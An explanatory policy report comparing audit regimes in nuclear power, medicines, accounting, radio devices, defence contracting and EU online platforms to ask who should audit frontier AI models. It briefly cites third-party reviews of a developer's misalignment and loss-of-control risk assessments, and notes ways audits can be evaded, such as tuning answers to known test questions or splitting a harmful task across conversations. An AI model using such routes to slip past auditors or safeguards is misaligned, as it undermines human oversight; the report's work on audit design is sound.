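# Who should audit frontier AI: what the audit regimes of aviation, medicines, finance and other high-risk industries show

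## What an audit is and who can carry one out

An audit is a structured check, by someone other than the people who did the work, of whether a company, product or claim meets a stated standard. High-risk industries rely heavily on audits because the maker of an aircraft or a medicine holds nearly all the evidence about its safety, keeps much of it secret, and has an interest in reading it favourably. Most outsiders could not interpret that evidence even if they had it, so someone with both access and expertise has to examine it. Industries differ widely in who does this. Some send government inspectors, others use private firms, and a few let the company's own staff do much of the auditing while a regulator supervises.

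Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, now raises the same problem. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish all its safety evidence, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. It lets selected outsiders see the material and publish their conclusions, including METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on a private version of the company's August 2026 risk report and on other unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Readers who have only the public documents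 cannot fully check either judgement and have to decide how far to trust METR.

### Audits, tests, inspections, licences and disclosures

A test is a measurement, such as a count of how many biology questions a model answers correctly. It becomes an audit, or part of one, when someone independent compares the result with a standard that the company has to meet. METR has made this distinction about its own work. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that the organisation never intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight, and that it ran evaluations and designed evaluation methods that governments or other auditors could use.

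An inspection is a way of gathering evidence, usually by visiting a site, reading records and questioning staff. It is also an audit if its purpose is to find out whether the company meets a standard. A licence is a permission that a public body grants, often on the basis of an audit, and can take away. Many auditors have no power to license anyone and can only report what they find. With disclosure, the company chooses what to publish, and nobody else has to check it.

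Researchers define "audit" differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "frontier AI auditing" for rigorous work by third parties with deep access to non-public information. This work combines evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or company, with verification, which checks whether a particular claim is true. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) uses "audit" much more loosely, to include exploratory evaluations and monitoring. A call for audits can therefore mean quite different amounts of scrutiny in different papers.

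Brundage and colleagues think companies should publish more about their systems, but give several reasons why publication would not be enough. A developer may keep its most dangerous system for internal use, or offer a version with fewer guardrails only to certain customers, and tests of the public product will not reveal the risk. Some details, such as how a model might help someone build a biological weapon, are dangerous to publish. Readers of a published evaluation also often cannot tell whether the company softened or left out bad results. Disclosure does help auditors by giving them claims to check, although a company that states only that "we thought about safety before deploying this system" gives them very little to verify.

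### The steps of an audit

Stein and colleagues divide any audit into three steps: developing the method and the rules, collecting the evidence, and judging it. They use the example of a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models. The auditor first chooses or builds a benchmark that fits the purpose of the audit, which may require an expert in a subject such as chemical weapons as well as a programmer. The auditor then runs the model through the benchmark, which can take considerable engineering to prepare the data and connect the software. Finally, the auditor judges the scores, decides whether more tests or corrective measures are necessary, and writes the report.

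An auditor can collect evidence without running any tests. For its 2025 review of an Anthropic pilot risk report, METR obtained existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. All of that evidence came from the company under review, as is common in auditing. This is one reason the rules on access matter.

The steps are separated here because different people can carry them out. A regulator can write the test, a private laboratory can run it, and the regulator can then make the decision. Whoever writes the method has considerable influence over what the others can find.

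A fourth task is checking the auditor. An outside body may re-examine a sample of the auditor's work or withdraw its accreditation, the formal recognition that it is competent and independent enough to do the job. Stein and colleagues treat this check as a small audit with the same steps. They leave publication and enforcement, which follow the report, out of their main analysis.

### Four kinds of auditor

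Stein and colleagues sort auditors by who appoints them. The table lists the usual strengths and weaknesses of each kind, which they drew from research on auditing.

| Auditor | Independence | Resources | Competence | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public body | The audited company neither picks nor pays it | Slow to expand | Grows where the public cares about the risk; rare skills are hard to hire | Legal powers and security clearances |
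| Outsider appointed by a public body | Good work wins the next appointment | Tendering causes delay | Specialists | Depends on clearance |
| Outsider chosen by the audited company | Leniency may win the next contract | A market can expand quickly | Specialists | Depends on clearance |
| Internal unit | Shares the company's commercial pressures | Already on hand | Knows the product best | Already inside |

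Real auditors stray from these ideal types. A state inspector may hope for a job at the company he inspects, or work for an agency under political pressure. A firm that a regulator appoints may also sell consulting to the company it audits, which brings back the conflict of interest that the appointment was supposed to remove. An internal unit has the best view of the product, but managers can keep documents from it, and it may know little about the product's effects on outsiders. The unit is somewhat more independent if it reports to the board instead of to those managers.

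The contract can matter as much as the category. METR's reviews of Anthropic belong in the third row because the company engaged the reviewer, but the terms changed within weeks. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For the November review, METR had much more to read. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers that it had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. The right to disclose redactions is useful even if the company never makes any, because it makes silent suppression harder.

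### An example: cybersecurity at a US nuclear plant

Stein and colleagues examine one case in detail, the cybersecurity of nuclear power plants in the United States. All four kinds of auditor help develop the rules and methods. Two of them, the public body and the plant operator's own staff, collect evidence through inspections and simulations. The public body is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency for nuclear safety, which can demand information at any time, without grounds for suspicion. Only the public side judges the evidence, and it also checks the auditors.

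The state is heavily involved in nuclear audits because a civil nuclear accident is about as bad as industrial accidents get and the information is highly sensitive. The study takes its severity rating from the British government's risk register, which classes such an accident as catastrophic. To see the information, a person needs a legitimate reason and has to pass further security checks. Both the severity and the sensitivity favour an auditor whom the operator neither picks nor pays. Public bodies usually cannot grow quickly, but this matters less in an industry with few companies, and public concern about nuclear risk makes it easier to fund the staff.

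Stein and colleagues estimate that this takes about 40 staff, but the figure is uncertain. They divided the 108 people of a larger unit evenly among its listed duties and counted three of those duties, only one of which is the cybersecurity programme itself. The study records who does what in each industry but does not measure how well it works, so it does not show that the arrangement keeps intruders out. Even in this regime, the most state-run of those studied, the operator supplies part of the evidence.

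### What there is to audit at an AI developer

Stein and colleagues distinguish three things an auditor can examine at an AI developer: its governance, its security and its models. A governance audit, done mostly by reading documents, covers how the company identifies risks, what level of risk it will accept, who is responsible for what, and what happens in an emergency. A security audit, which is most like the nuclear example, checks whether a thief or a disloyal employee could get at the company's software and data, including the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. A model audit examines what the model can do and how it behaves. Its methods include benchmarks, adversarial tests in which experts try to provoke dangerous output, and studies of how people use the model and how it affects society.

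Brundage and colleagues think it is a mistake to concentrate on the model, as public debate tends to do, because harm can come from a system that a company never releases, and sound findings about one component can mislead people about the whole. For example, a model might pass every behavioural test while the company stores its weights where an intruder can copy them.

How much a model audit can find depends on the auditor's access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines levels of access, and later work has built on its definitions. With black-box access, the auditor can send the model inputs and read its outputs, which is enough for benchmarks and hand-written attacks. Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word, which an auditor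 can use to steer an attack. White-box access covers everything in the model, including its weights. The auditor can then calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards failure, study the internal mechanisms behind a behaviour, or fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to see whether it has a hidden harmful ability.

Full access to the model does not include the training data, the source code or the results of the company's own tests. Casper and colleagues call access to these "outside-the-box", and governance audits rely on it almost entirely. Casper and colleagues also describe a compromise for companies that fear theft, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights.

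*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) presents black-box access as the minimum that any AI audit needs, and points out that AI is unusually well suited to it because an auditor can query a model repeatedly to see how it would behave in practice. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient*, however, Casper and colleagues argue that auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and that a developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to those without fixing the underlying flaw. The two positions are compatible, since black-box access can be a sensible minimum without being enough for a thorough audit.

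Papers define these labels differently. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. An auditor who reads it has grey-box access as Brundage and colleagues define it, but may have only black-box access under the definitions in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after an incident, uses "grey-box" for access to the logs and settings available to a business that deploys another company's model. Charnock and colleagues also treat information and time as separate from access to the model. Their example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model of 2025, which the UK government's AI Security Institute and the private evaluator Apollo Research each had less than a week to examine. An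 auditor who has only four days may well learn less, even with full access to a model's internals, than one who can only query the model but has two months.

Opinion on who should audit frontier AI falls into four camps. Supporters of state inspection point to nuclear power and medicines, where public officials judge the evidence themselves. Supporters of private auditors under public oversight point to company accounts, radio devices and large online platforms. Supporters of self-checking point to aviation and electricity, where company staff do much of the checking and regulators supervise them. A fourth camp would match the auditor to the risk, and relies on Stein and colleagues' comparison of nine industries, including aviation, nuclear cybersecurity, accounting and radio equipment.

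## The case for inspection by the state: nuclear power and medicines

Supporters of state inspection argue that a public inspector draws the same salary whatever he finds and has no client to please, unlike an auditor whom the company picks and pays. The law lets him enter the site and demand records, whereas a private auditor usually sees only what the contract or the company allows. If the inspector finds something dangerous, his agency can order the company to stop or ask a court to do so. A private auditor can write a critical report or resign, but has to rely on others to act.

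The need for secrecy strengthens the case for state inspection, because each additional firm that holds dangerous details about a reactor or a model increases the risk of a leak. Governments already store classified material, and they can compare a company's evidence with intelligence about real attackers that the company may never see.

A public agency also sees every company in its industry, so when it finds a fault at one, it knows where to look at the others. Stein and colleagues point out that the private parties who learn the most from inside access do not always share what they learn, citing oil companies' research on climate change and the information that auditors withheld in the Enron scandal. They found that regulators in medicine, aviation and nuclear cybersecurity learned from continued access, wrote more standardised guidelines, and in time could leave some of the auditing to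 private firms. On that reading, direct inspection is partly a way for the state to learn how to audit while nobody yet knows how to do it well, so that it can hand over the routine parts later.

### How the United States licenses and inspects nuclear plants

A company needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States. It submits a safety analysis that covers the site, the design and how the plant would behave in an accident. NRC engineers check the analysis, send back questions and write their own evaluation. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a standing panel of outside experts, gives a second opinion, and the NRC holds a hearing before it allows construction, even if nobody objects to the plant. Under the older procedure, the company later needs a second licence to operate the plant; a newer procedure combines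 the two licences. Under both, the company produces most of the evidence, but it must also prove to the NRC that the plant should be licensed.

At least two NRC employees, known as resident inspectors, work at every operating plant. They watch tests and repairs, visit the control room and read the operator's own log of faults. Specialists from regional offices visit to inspect areas such as engineering, radiation protection and emergency planning. When the present system, the Reactor Oversight Process, began in April 2000, the NRC set the normal amount of inspection at about 2,165 hours per site a year. Every three months, operators also send the NRC performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, which it publishes with the inspection reports. Operators review one another's plants through an industry body, but this does not replace the official inspections.

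The NRC colour-codes each finding by its significance for safety or security. Green means very low significance, white low to moderate, yellow substantial and red high. Any finding worse than green requires the NRC to do supplemental inspections, according to Power Magazine. The agency then combines findings and indicators to place the plant in one of the five columns of its action matrix.

| Column | Usual response |
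|---|---|
| Licensee response | Baseline inspections only; the operator corrects its own problems |
| Regulatory response | An extra inspection of the problem and its causes |
| Degraded performance | A broader extra inspection |
| Multiple or repetitive degraded cornerstone | A wide-ranging inspection of the whole plant, with senior NRC managers involved |
| Unacceptable performance | The operator may not run the plant |

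The NRC calls an area of safety, such as emergency preparedness, a "cornerstone". The matrix makes the response fairly predictable, because inspectors cannot choose the punishment themselves and operators know in advance how the NRC will respond to poor performance. Very few plants reach the more serious categories. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, 90 of the 95 reactors were in the best category for 2025, and the other five were in the second because they had one or two items of low safety significance to resolve.

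### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to revise its inspection process and security rules to reduce unnecessary burdens and respond to credible risks. The agency cut inspection in two stages. During 2025 it guided inspectors towards the minimum number of samples for each procedure, when they had previously aimed for a number between the minimum and the maximum, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). In March 2026 the commissioners voted for a smaller baseline programme. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* puts the total reduction in baseline inspection hours at 38%, including the 2025 changes and proposed security changes.

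The resident inspectors stay, and operators still have to correct every violation. However, the NRC will document fewer findings of very low significance, and its staff will work remotely where documents and interviews are enough. Security inspections will use about half as many resources as before. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that by 2028 operators will run the mock attacks that test a plant's guards, while the NRC observes. Companies will therefore collect some of the evidence that the state used to collect, in the industry that supporters of state inspection cite most readily.

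The agency has also streamlined the compulsory licensing hearing, according to Morgan Lewis. PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Safety Panel Trims Agenda After New Order* describes a notice that will limit the Advisory Committee's licensing reviews to truly novel and noteworthy issues.

The NRC defends the inspection cuts with its own records. It reviewed findings going back to 2000, concluded that plants had improved, and identified subjects on which inspectors spent many hours and found very little. A single national inspectorate makes this kind of learning possible. However, the records are weaker evidence that the hours were unnecessary. Operators may have performed well partly because they expected inspections, and the records cannot separate that effect from a real change in how operators run their plants. The next review will also have less evidence, because inspectors will take fewer samples and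 write up fewer minor findings. The commissioners did tell NRC staff to check, 24 months after the new engineering inspections begin, how well they work.

Congress has begun to ask similar questions. In a letter to the NRC's chairman, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) counted 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents under revision, and questioned whether the agency had adequately evaluated the combined effect of the changes on safety and on its own independence. The NRC is making these changes with fewer staff. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 report from the audit office of Congress, found a net loss of about 500 staff in two years, mostly through voluntary retirement.

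The episode qualifies the claim that a state inspector has nobody to please. No operator could have dismissed the NRC or cut its hours by 38%, but a president could direct the agency to inspect less, and the agency did so. Supporters of state inspection can fairly answer that this happened in public, with votes and published papers that a Senate committee could then challenge, whereas a company that switches to a more lenient private auditor need not explain itself to anyone.

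### How the United States approves and inspects medicines

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) controls which new drugs can be sold. A company that wants to try a new drug on people first sends the agency its laboratory and animal data, and the FDA has 30 days to block the trial. The company then runs and pays for the clinical trials, usually in three phases of increasing size. If the results are good enough, it applies for approval and submits the data on individual patients as well as its own summary. FDA doctors, chemists and statisticians examine these data and can redo the company's calculations. Inspectors may visit the factory and the hospitals that ran the trials. The agency then either approves the drug or sends a letter listing the problems with the application, and the company cannot sell the drug until it has fixed them.

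The thalidomide case explains much of the system's appeal. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, refused to approve the sedative on the evidence its American distributor had supplied. She kept asking for more until doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. At the time, a new drug could go on sale if the agency did not object within a set period. Since 1962, Congress has required companies to wait for approval and to show that their drugs are effective as well as safe.

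The FDA reviews medical devices according to their risk. Simple products such as bandages mostly need no review. Makers of many moderate-risk devices must show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The riskiest devices, such as heart valves, need their own evidence of safety and effectiveness. Stein and colleagues estimated in 2024, before the federal job cuts of 2025, that about 1,200 FDA staff worked on auditing devices. Technical specialists made up more than 70% of the agency's auditing teams, because the agency judges the products themselves and not just another auditor's paperwork. In Europe, private firms certify most devices that need an outside check.

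The FDA can continue to inspect a factory after approving its product. Inspectors have a legal right to enter at reasonable times, with or without an appointment, and refusing them is an offence. At the end of a visit the inspector gives the managers a written list of the problems he has seen. The agency considers the company's reply and classifies the inspection as no action, voluntary action (the company makes corrections without formal pressure) or official action. An official action classification can lead to a public warning letter, and the FDA can hold up pending applications that depend on the factory. It can also stop a foreign factory's product at the border. Its powers inside the country are more limited. It normally has to go to court to seize goods or shut down a production line, and it can order the recall of a dangerous device but only request the recall of most drugs.

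In both regimes, companies supply much of the evidence, while the state sets the requirements, inspects sites to check the evidence, and decides whether to grant approval. Under a similar regime for AI, a developer could still run most of its own tests, provided that officials could choose some of them, repeat others and reject the results.

The two regimes differ in when the state steps in. A drug can harm few people outside the trials until it goes on sale, so a check before sale can prevent most of the harm. A reactor can harm its neighbours as soon as it runs, so the NRC must approve it before anyone builds it. A frontier model resembles a reactor if it can cause damage while the developer is still using it internally. In that case, a check only before release would come too late.

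### The proposal to block unsafe models

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, applied this approach to his own industry in June 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compares frontier models with cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed. He takes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, as his template. Models above a threshold of computing power would have to be tested for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests revealed an unacceptable danger.

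Amodei leaves open who would do the testing. It could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. He wants the state to hold the power to stop a model but would accept private testers, so he only partly supports state inspection. The FAA is a natural example of this mixture because it also lets others, including manufacturers' own employees, do much of the checking.

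The Advanced AI Framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay shows the difference more clearly. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Each would have to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator within six months after the law is enacted. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, test the most capable models, question the company and publish a review.

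A government agency would then review the paperwork. It could act if documents were missing, if the evaluator lacked the necessary independence, skill, time or access, or if either the company's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe. Possible remedies include fines, a ban on deploying further models and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic also lists safeguards against overreach that lawmakers could adopt, including one that would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of the risk.

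With that safeguard, the agency would have much less authority than the NRC or the FDA. Frances Kelsey could hold up thalidomide because the evidence did not satisfy her. An AI official in her position could object that the evaluator was unqualified or had been rushed, but could do nothing if a competent evaluator with good access wrongly found the model safe. None of the framework's options would make every release wait for official approval, as a new drug must. Anthropic presents the arrangement partly as a response to a profession of independent evaluators that is still immature, and it suggests that government evaluators could later supplement or even replace the private ones.

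Even so, the proposal goes further than the main alternative. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts it with a plan that OpenAI had published eight days earlier, under which the evaluator cannot block deployment.

Amodei has since moved closer to the nuclear model. In November 2026, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* set out five principles for legislation. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, he now wants the government to be able to block training and internal use as well as commercial release. He would also require companies to admit embedded evaluators with roughly the access of an employee, similar to the NRC's resident inspectors. He wants the rules to be compulsory because one careless company could endanger the public even if all the others behaved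 well.

Stein and colleagues give the state a more direct role in a narrower area. They recommend that public bodies take part in model tests that concern critical risks such as national security, need grey-box or white-box access, and expose sensitive information. An official team might work with government-appointed experts and senior people from the developer. Private firms under public oversight could handle standard benchmarks and most governance and security audits, because these are more routine and usually reveal less that an attacker could use. They think a public body could manage the number of sensitive tests, since only a few companies can afford to train frontier models. They infer this division of labour from what other industries do, not from how well it works there.

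### Delay, cost and outdated standards

The most common complaint about state approval is that it takes too long. Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European system, and blames this partly on regulators' assumption that most candidates will fail or prove unsafe. A frontier model, by contrast, may be obsolete within a year. Delay also harms patients, but those who die waiting for a good drug are much harder to identify than the victims of a bad one, so an agency has more to fear from approving too much than from approving too little.

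The comparison exaggerates the problem for AI, because trials in patients take up most of those years. The FDA aims to review a standard application in about ten months. Testers can query a model thousands of times in a day, and could begin while the developer is still training it. Amodei would also limit the agency to four risks, so it would not have to judge everything a model does. But he warns in the same essay that a surge of AI-designed drugs could overload the FDA, and an AI agency could also be overloaded if many more companies crossed the threshold. A deadline alone would not solve this, since the agency would have to choose between approving models it had not properly examined and blocking models because it lacked staff.

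Staff are the main cost. Stein and colleagues think that a single threat could occupy up to a dozen auditors, and that a jurisdiction the size of the United States might need hundreds in all. They estimated this by scaling other regulators' staff to the revenue of the American AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024. Scaling from medical device regulation gives 100 to 200 people, from aviation 600 to 900, and from nuclear cybersecurity 1,250 to 2,000. The range is wide, so the estimate mainly shows that a few dozen officials would probably not be enough.

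Taxpayers need not pay the full cost of state inspection. The NRC recovers much of its budget from the companies it regulates, through annual fees and charges for particular services. This does not create the conflict of interest that private auditors face, because an operator that dislikes a finding cannot switch to another regulator.

Amodei takes the danger of fixing a standard too early more seriously. He cites the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that people can rarely foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Anthropic has had this problem with its own voluntary safety rules. He writes that under a rigid list of requirements, a company could well spend 95% of its compliance effort on items that matter very little while the list omits some of the largest risks. He therefore favoured only disclosure rules in 2023 and 2024, and he supports binding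 tests now because he thinks the main risks have become clear. Nuclear regulation shows how slowly official standards can adapt. The NRC wrote its licensing rules with large water-cooled reactors in mind, and Congress told it in 2019 to produce a framework for newer designs. Nuclear News reported that the agency finalised that framework in March 2026.

The usual solution is to name the risks in the statute and leave the tests to the agency, which can change them without a new law. Anthropic's framework does this and adds a review, at least once a year, of which developers the rules cover. But this flexibility gives officials more discretion, which a government could use to favour one company or punish another. According to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), the US Commerce Department has already required Anthropic to suspend foreign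 users' access to two of its models, on June 12, the day after Amodei's essay appeared. To protect against misuse, Anthropic suggests making the agency sue for most remedies. In an emergency, the agency could impose a temporary order, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

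## The case for private auditors under public oversight: company accounts, radio devices and online platforms

A government that inspects AI developers itself can cut the inspections for political reasons, or use them against a company it dislikes. Supporters of private auditors would have the state write the rules, decide who may audit and punish bad auditors, while private firms collect and judge the evidence. Brundage and colleagues favour this arrangement partly because it spreads power. Governments will in any case have a large say over AI through regulation and national security policy, and using private auditors would keep most of the auditing outside government.

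The practical argument for private auditors is that they can recruit more easily than most governments, which struggle to hire and keep people who understand frontier models. A private firm can pay the market rate, take on more staff as soon as clients sign contracts, and spread the cost of rare specialists over many companies. Such a market can grow large. In product testing, the safety mark of Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation, appears on 22 billion products a year. However, Brundage and colleagues also note that a handful of big firms dominate product testing, and that often not all manufacturers took part until the law required it.

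Private AI auditing would start with few specialists. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised non-profits and government institutes together had only a few hundred full-time staff working on the safety of frontier AI. METR had 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research 15 to 20, while the UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. At least one government has therefore hired specialists faster than the best-known private evaluators.

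### Company accounts

A company listed on a US stock exchange writes its own accounts, and its chief executive and finance chief certify them. The audit committee, a group of directors independent of management, appoints an outside audit firm, sets its fee and oversees its work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave these duties to the committee instead of the managers, according to a review of the law by EY (2017), one of the largest audit firms. The firm checks samples of transactions and asks banks to confirm balances. At larger companies it also tests the internal controls, the procedures meant to catch errors and theft. It then gives an opinion on whether the accounts are fairly stated.

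The same Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that registers audit firms, inspects their work and can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies. Congress passed the Act after the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had paid its auditor about as much for consulting as for auditing. Audit firms must follow the board's auditing and quality-control standards and its independence rules, according to the Center for Audit Quality (2021), an industry body. The board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least every three years.

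The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets, oversees the board. The SEC appoints the board's five members and approves the board's rules, standards and budget, according to the PCAOB. Fees on listed companies and brokers fund the board, so it does not depend on the audit firms for income.

Normally, nobody in government repeats the audit. An audit firm samples a company's transactions, the PCAOB samples the firm's audit files, and the SEC relies on the PCAOB. This costs the state little, but all three can miss a false entry. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the PCAOB's staff found continued improvement in audits in the 2025 inspections.

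Brundage and colleagues compare a company's financial statements with an AI developer's system cards, which report a model's test results and risks. They also compare a company's internal controls with a developer's safety and security measures. The parallel is weaker on standards, because accountants have detailed rules on what a company must report and how, whereas developers still decide much of what goes into a system card.

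### Radio devices and defence contractors

A badly made phone or router can interfere with other people's signals, so the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) limits the frequencies and power that radio devices sold in the United States may use. Manufacturers send devices that transmit by radio to a private, accredited laboratory, which measures their emissions. A private certification body then reviews the results and issues the certificate on the FCC's behalf. Separate accreditation bodies assess the laboratories and certification bodies against international standards, and the FCC decides which of them to recognise.

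The FCC still does some of the work itself. If a technology is too new to have a settled test method, the certification body must consult the agency first. Certification bodies must also retest a sample of the products they have approved, and the FCC can demand a device from the manufacturer and test it in its own laboratory. It can cancel certificates and withdraw recognition from laboratories, as it has recently done.

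The FCC once approved these devices itself. It began to share the task with private bodies around 2000 and handed over the remaining certifications in 2015, by which time the tests were routine. The European Union delegates even more, letting manufacturers themselves declare that many radio devices comply if they test the devices against common standards, keep the technical records and accept legal responsibility. An accredited outside body has to check the riskier devices.

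Private checking suits radio devices because the standard consists largely of numbers. If one laboratory reports a false measurement, another can repeat the test and expose it. Few questions about a frontier model have answers that a second auditor could check as easily.

The US Defense Department uses private assessors to check that contractors protect its information on their computers. For years it let contractors attest to their own cybersecurity, and many had not taken the measures they claimed. It therefore created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), in which who assesses a contractor depends on how sensitive the information is.

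| Information held | Requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic contract information | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| Sensitive but unclassified information | 110 | Usually an accredited private assessor, every three years; sometimes the contractor |
| The most sensitive unclassified information | 24 more | Government assessors, every three years |

A private accreditation body, the Cyber AB, authorises the assessors under the department's supervision. Government staff first check the security of each assessment firm's network, since the firm will see its clients' weaknesses. A firm may not certify a contractor it has recently advised. In its 2024 rule, the department estimated that more than 76,000 companies would need a private assessment and about 1,500 a government one.

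No agency could easily visit 76,000 companies, which is why a government might turn to private auditors. But frontier AI has only a few developers, and they hold some of the most sensitive information in any industry, so they resemble the 1,500 contractors that the Defense Department assesses itself. The case for private AI auditors therefore has to rest more on expertise and independence from government than on the number of companies.

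### Online platforms in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online platforms, which are closer to AI than company accounts or radio devices are. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children. Under Article 37 they must also pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor must judge with "a reasonable level of assurance" whether the platform meets all its obligations under the Act, as *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) explains.

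The platform chooses the auditor, but the audit firm must not have sold it related services in the previous year, audit it for more than ten years in a row, or accept a fee that depends on the result. The article, as reproduced in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), requires the auditor to give an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform then has a month to adopt them or justify doing something else, and later publishes the report without its confidential parts.

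The European Commission can investigate the largest platforms itself and fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million after its own investigation. However, the Act did not create an equivalent of the PCAOB to inspect the auditors' files.

The platforms published the first reports in late 2024. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) lists many of them, including reports on Facebook, YouTube, Snapchat, Apple's App Store and several Google services. EY wrote some of them, including the one on Pinterest, which the company published with redactions. Several auditors gave negative opinions, so companies that choose and pay their auditors do not always get a clean report. But under the Commission's rules, failure on a single obligation makes the whole opinion negative, so readers have to study the individual findings to learn whether a platform left a detail out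 of its terms of service or has an algorithm that endangers children.

Critics mostly object to the methods. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* warns that traditional audit firms, with their standardised procedures, tight timetables and chains of subcontractors, could displace the more searching methods that researchers have developed. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) proposes testing the platforms' algorithms directly. An auditor could, for instance, set up an account for a fictional teenager and record what the platform recommends. *Doing Audits Right?* suggests that auditors sample a platform's content and assess whether it is legal. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) argues for a larger role for civil society.

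These criticisms matter for AI because a developer, like a platform, can have an impressive risk assessment procedure that fails to find the risks, and an auditor who reads only the procedure will not notice the failure.

### Auditing the whole AI company

Brundage and colleagues set out the most detailed proposal for private auditing of frontier AI. Their auditors would cover four kinds of risk:

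- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour by AI systems
- theft of, or tampering with, models and data
- harm that arises from how people relate to AI, such as emotional dependence

For each, the standard would come from the company's own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry.

Auditors would audit the company as a whole, since a favourable audit of its best-known model reveals little about a riskier one that it uses only internally. An audited system can also change soon afterwards if an engineer loosens a filter or connects a new tool. Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe in combination. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in one conversation may still help a user who splits the task among several.

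The auditors would therefore examine the company's AI systems, computing hardware and decision-making together. Hardware records are useful because training a large model takes a great deal of computing power. A company that cannot account for much of its computing may not understand its own activities, or may be hiding a model from the auditor. Interviews can show auditors whether staff follow the written rules. Because few organisations have all the necessary skills, a lead auditor would take responsibility for the whole audit and hire specialists in subjects such as biosecurity.

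Each audit conclusion would also name the model version and safety settings it covered, and would expire if these changed materially. Some checks would be continuous, and others would follow a new release or an incident. Matters that change more slowly, such as governance, might need a thorough review only once or twice a year.

Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, and could gain from a larger market for these services. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, runs AVERI, a non-profit that promotes frontier AI auditing. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes the organisation as a kind of think tank that plans some pilot audits but is not trying to become the main auditor.

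### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state how much confidence each audit can support. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in what auditors see and what they must take on trust. The dates in the table are their estimates from January 2026.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What it takes on trust | Rough cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
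| AAL-1, limited | For weeks or a few months: several versions of one system, their written reasoning, some internal documents | Most of what the company states | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | For months: parts of the models' internals, samples of training logs, computing records, safety decisions, staff in several departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving it | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
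| AAL-3, high | For years: all models' internals, training data, any process or decision, continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
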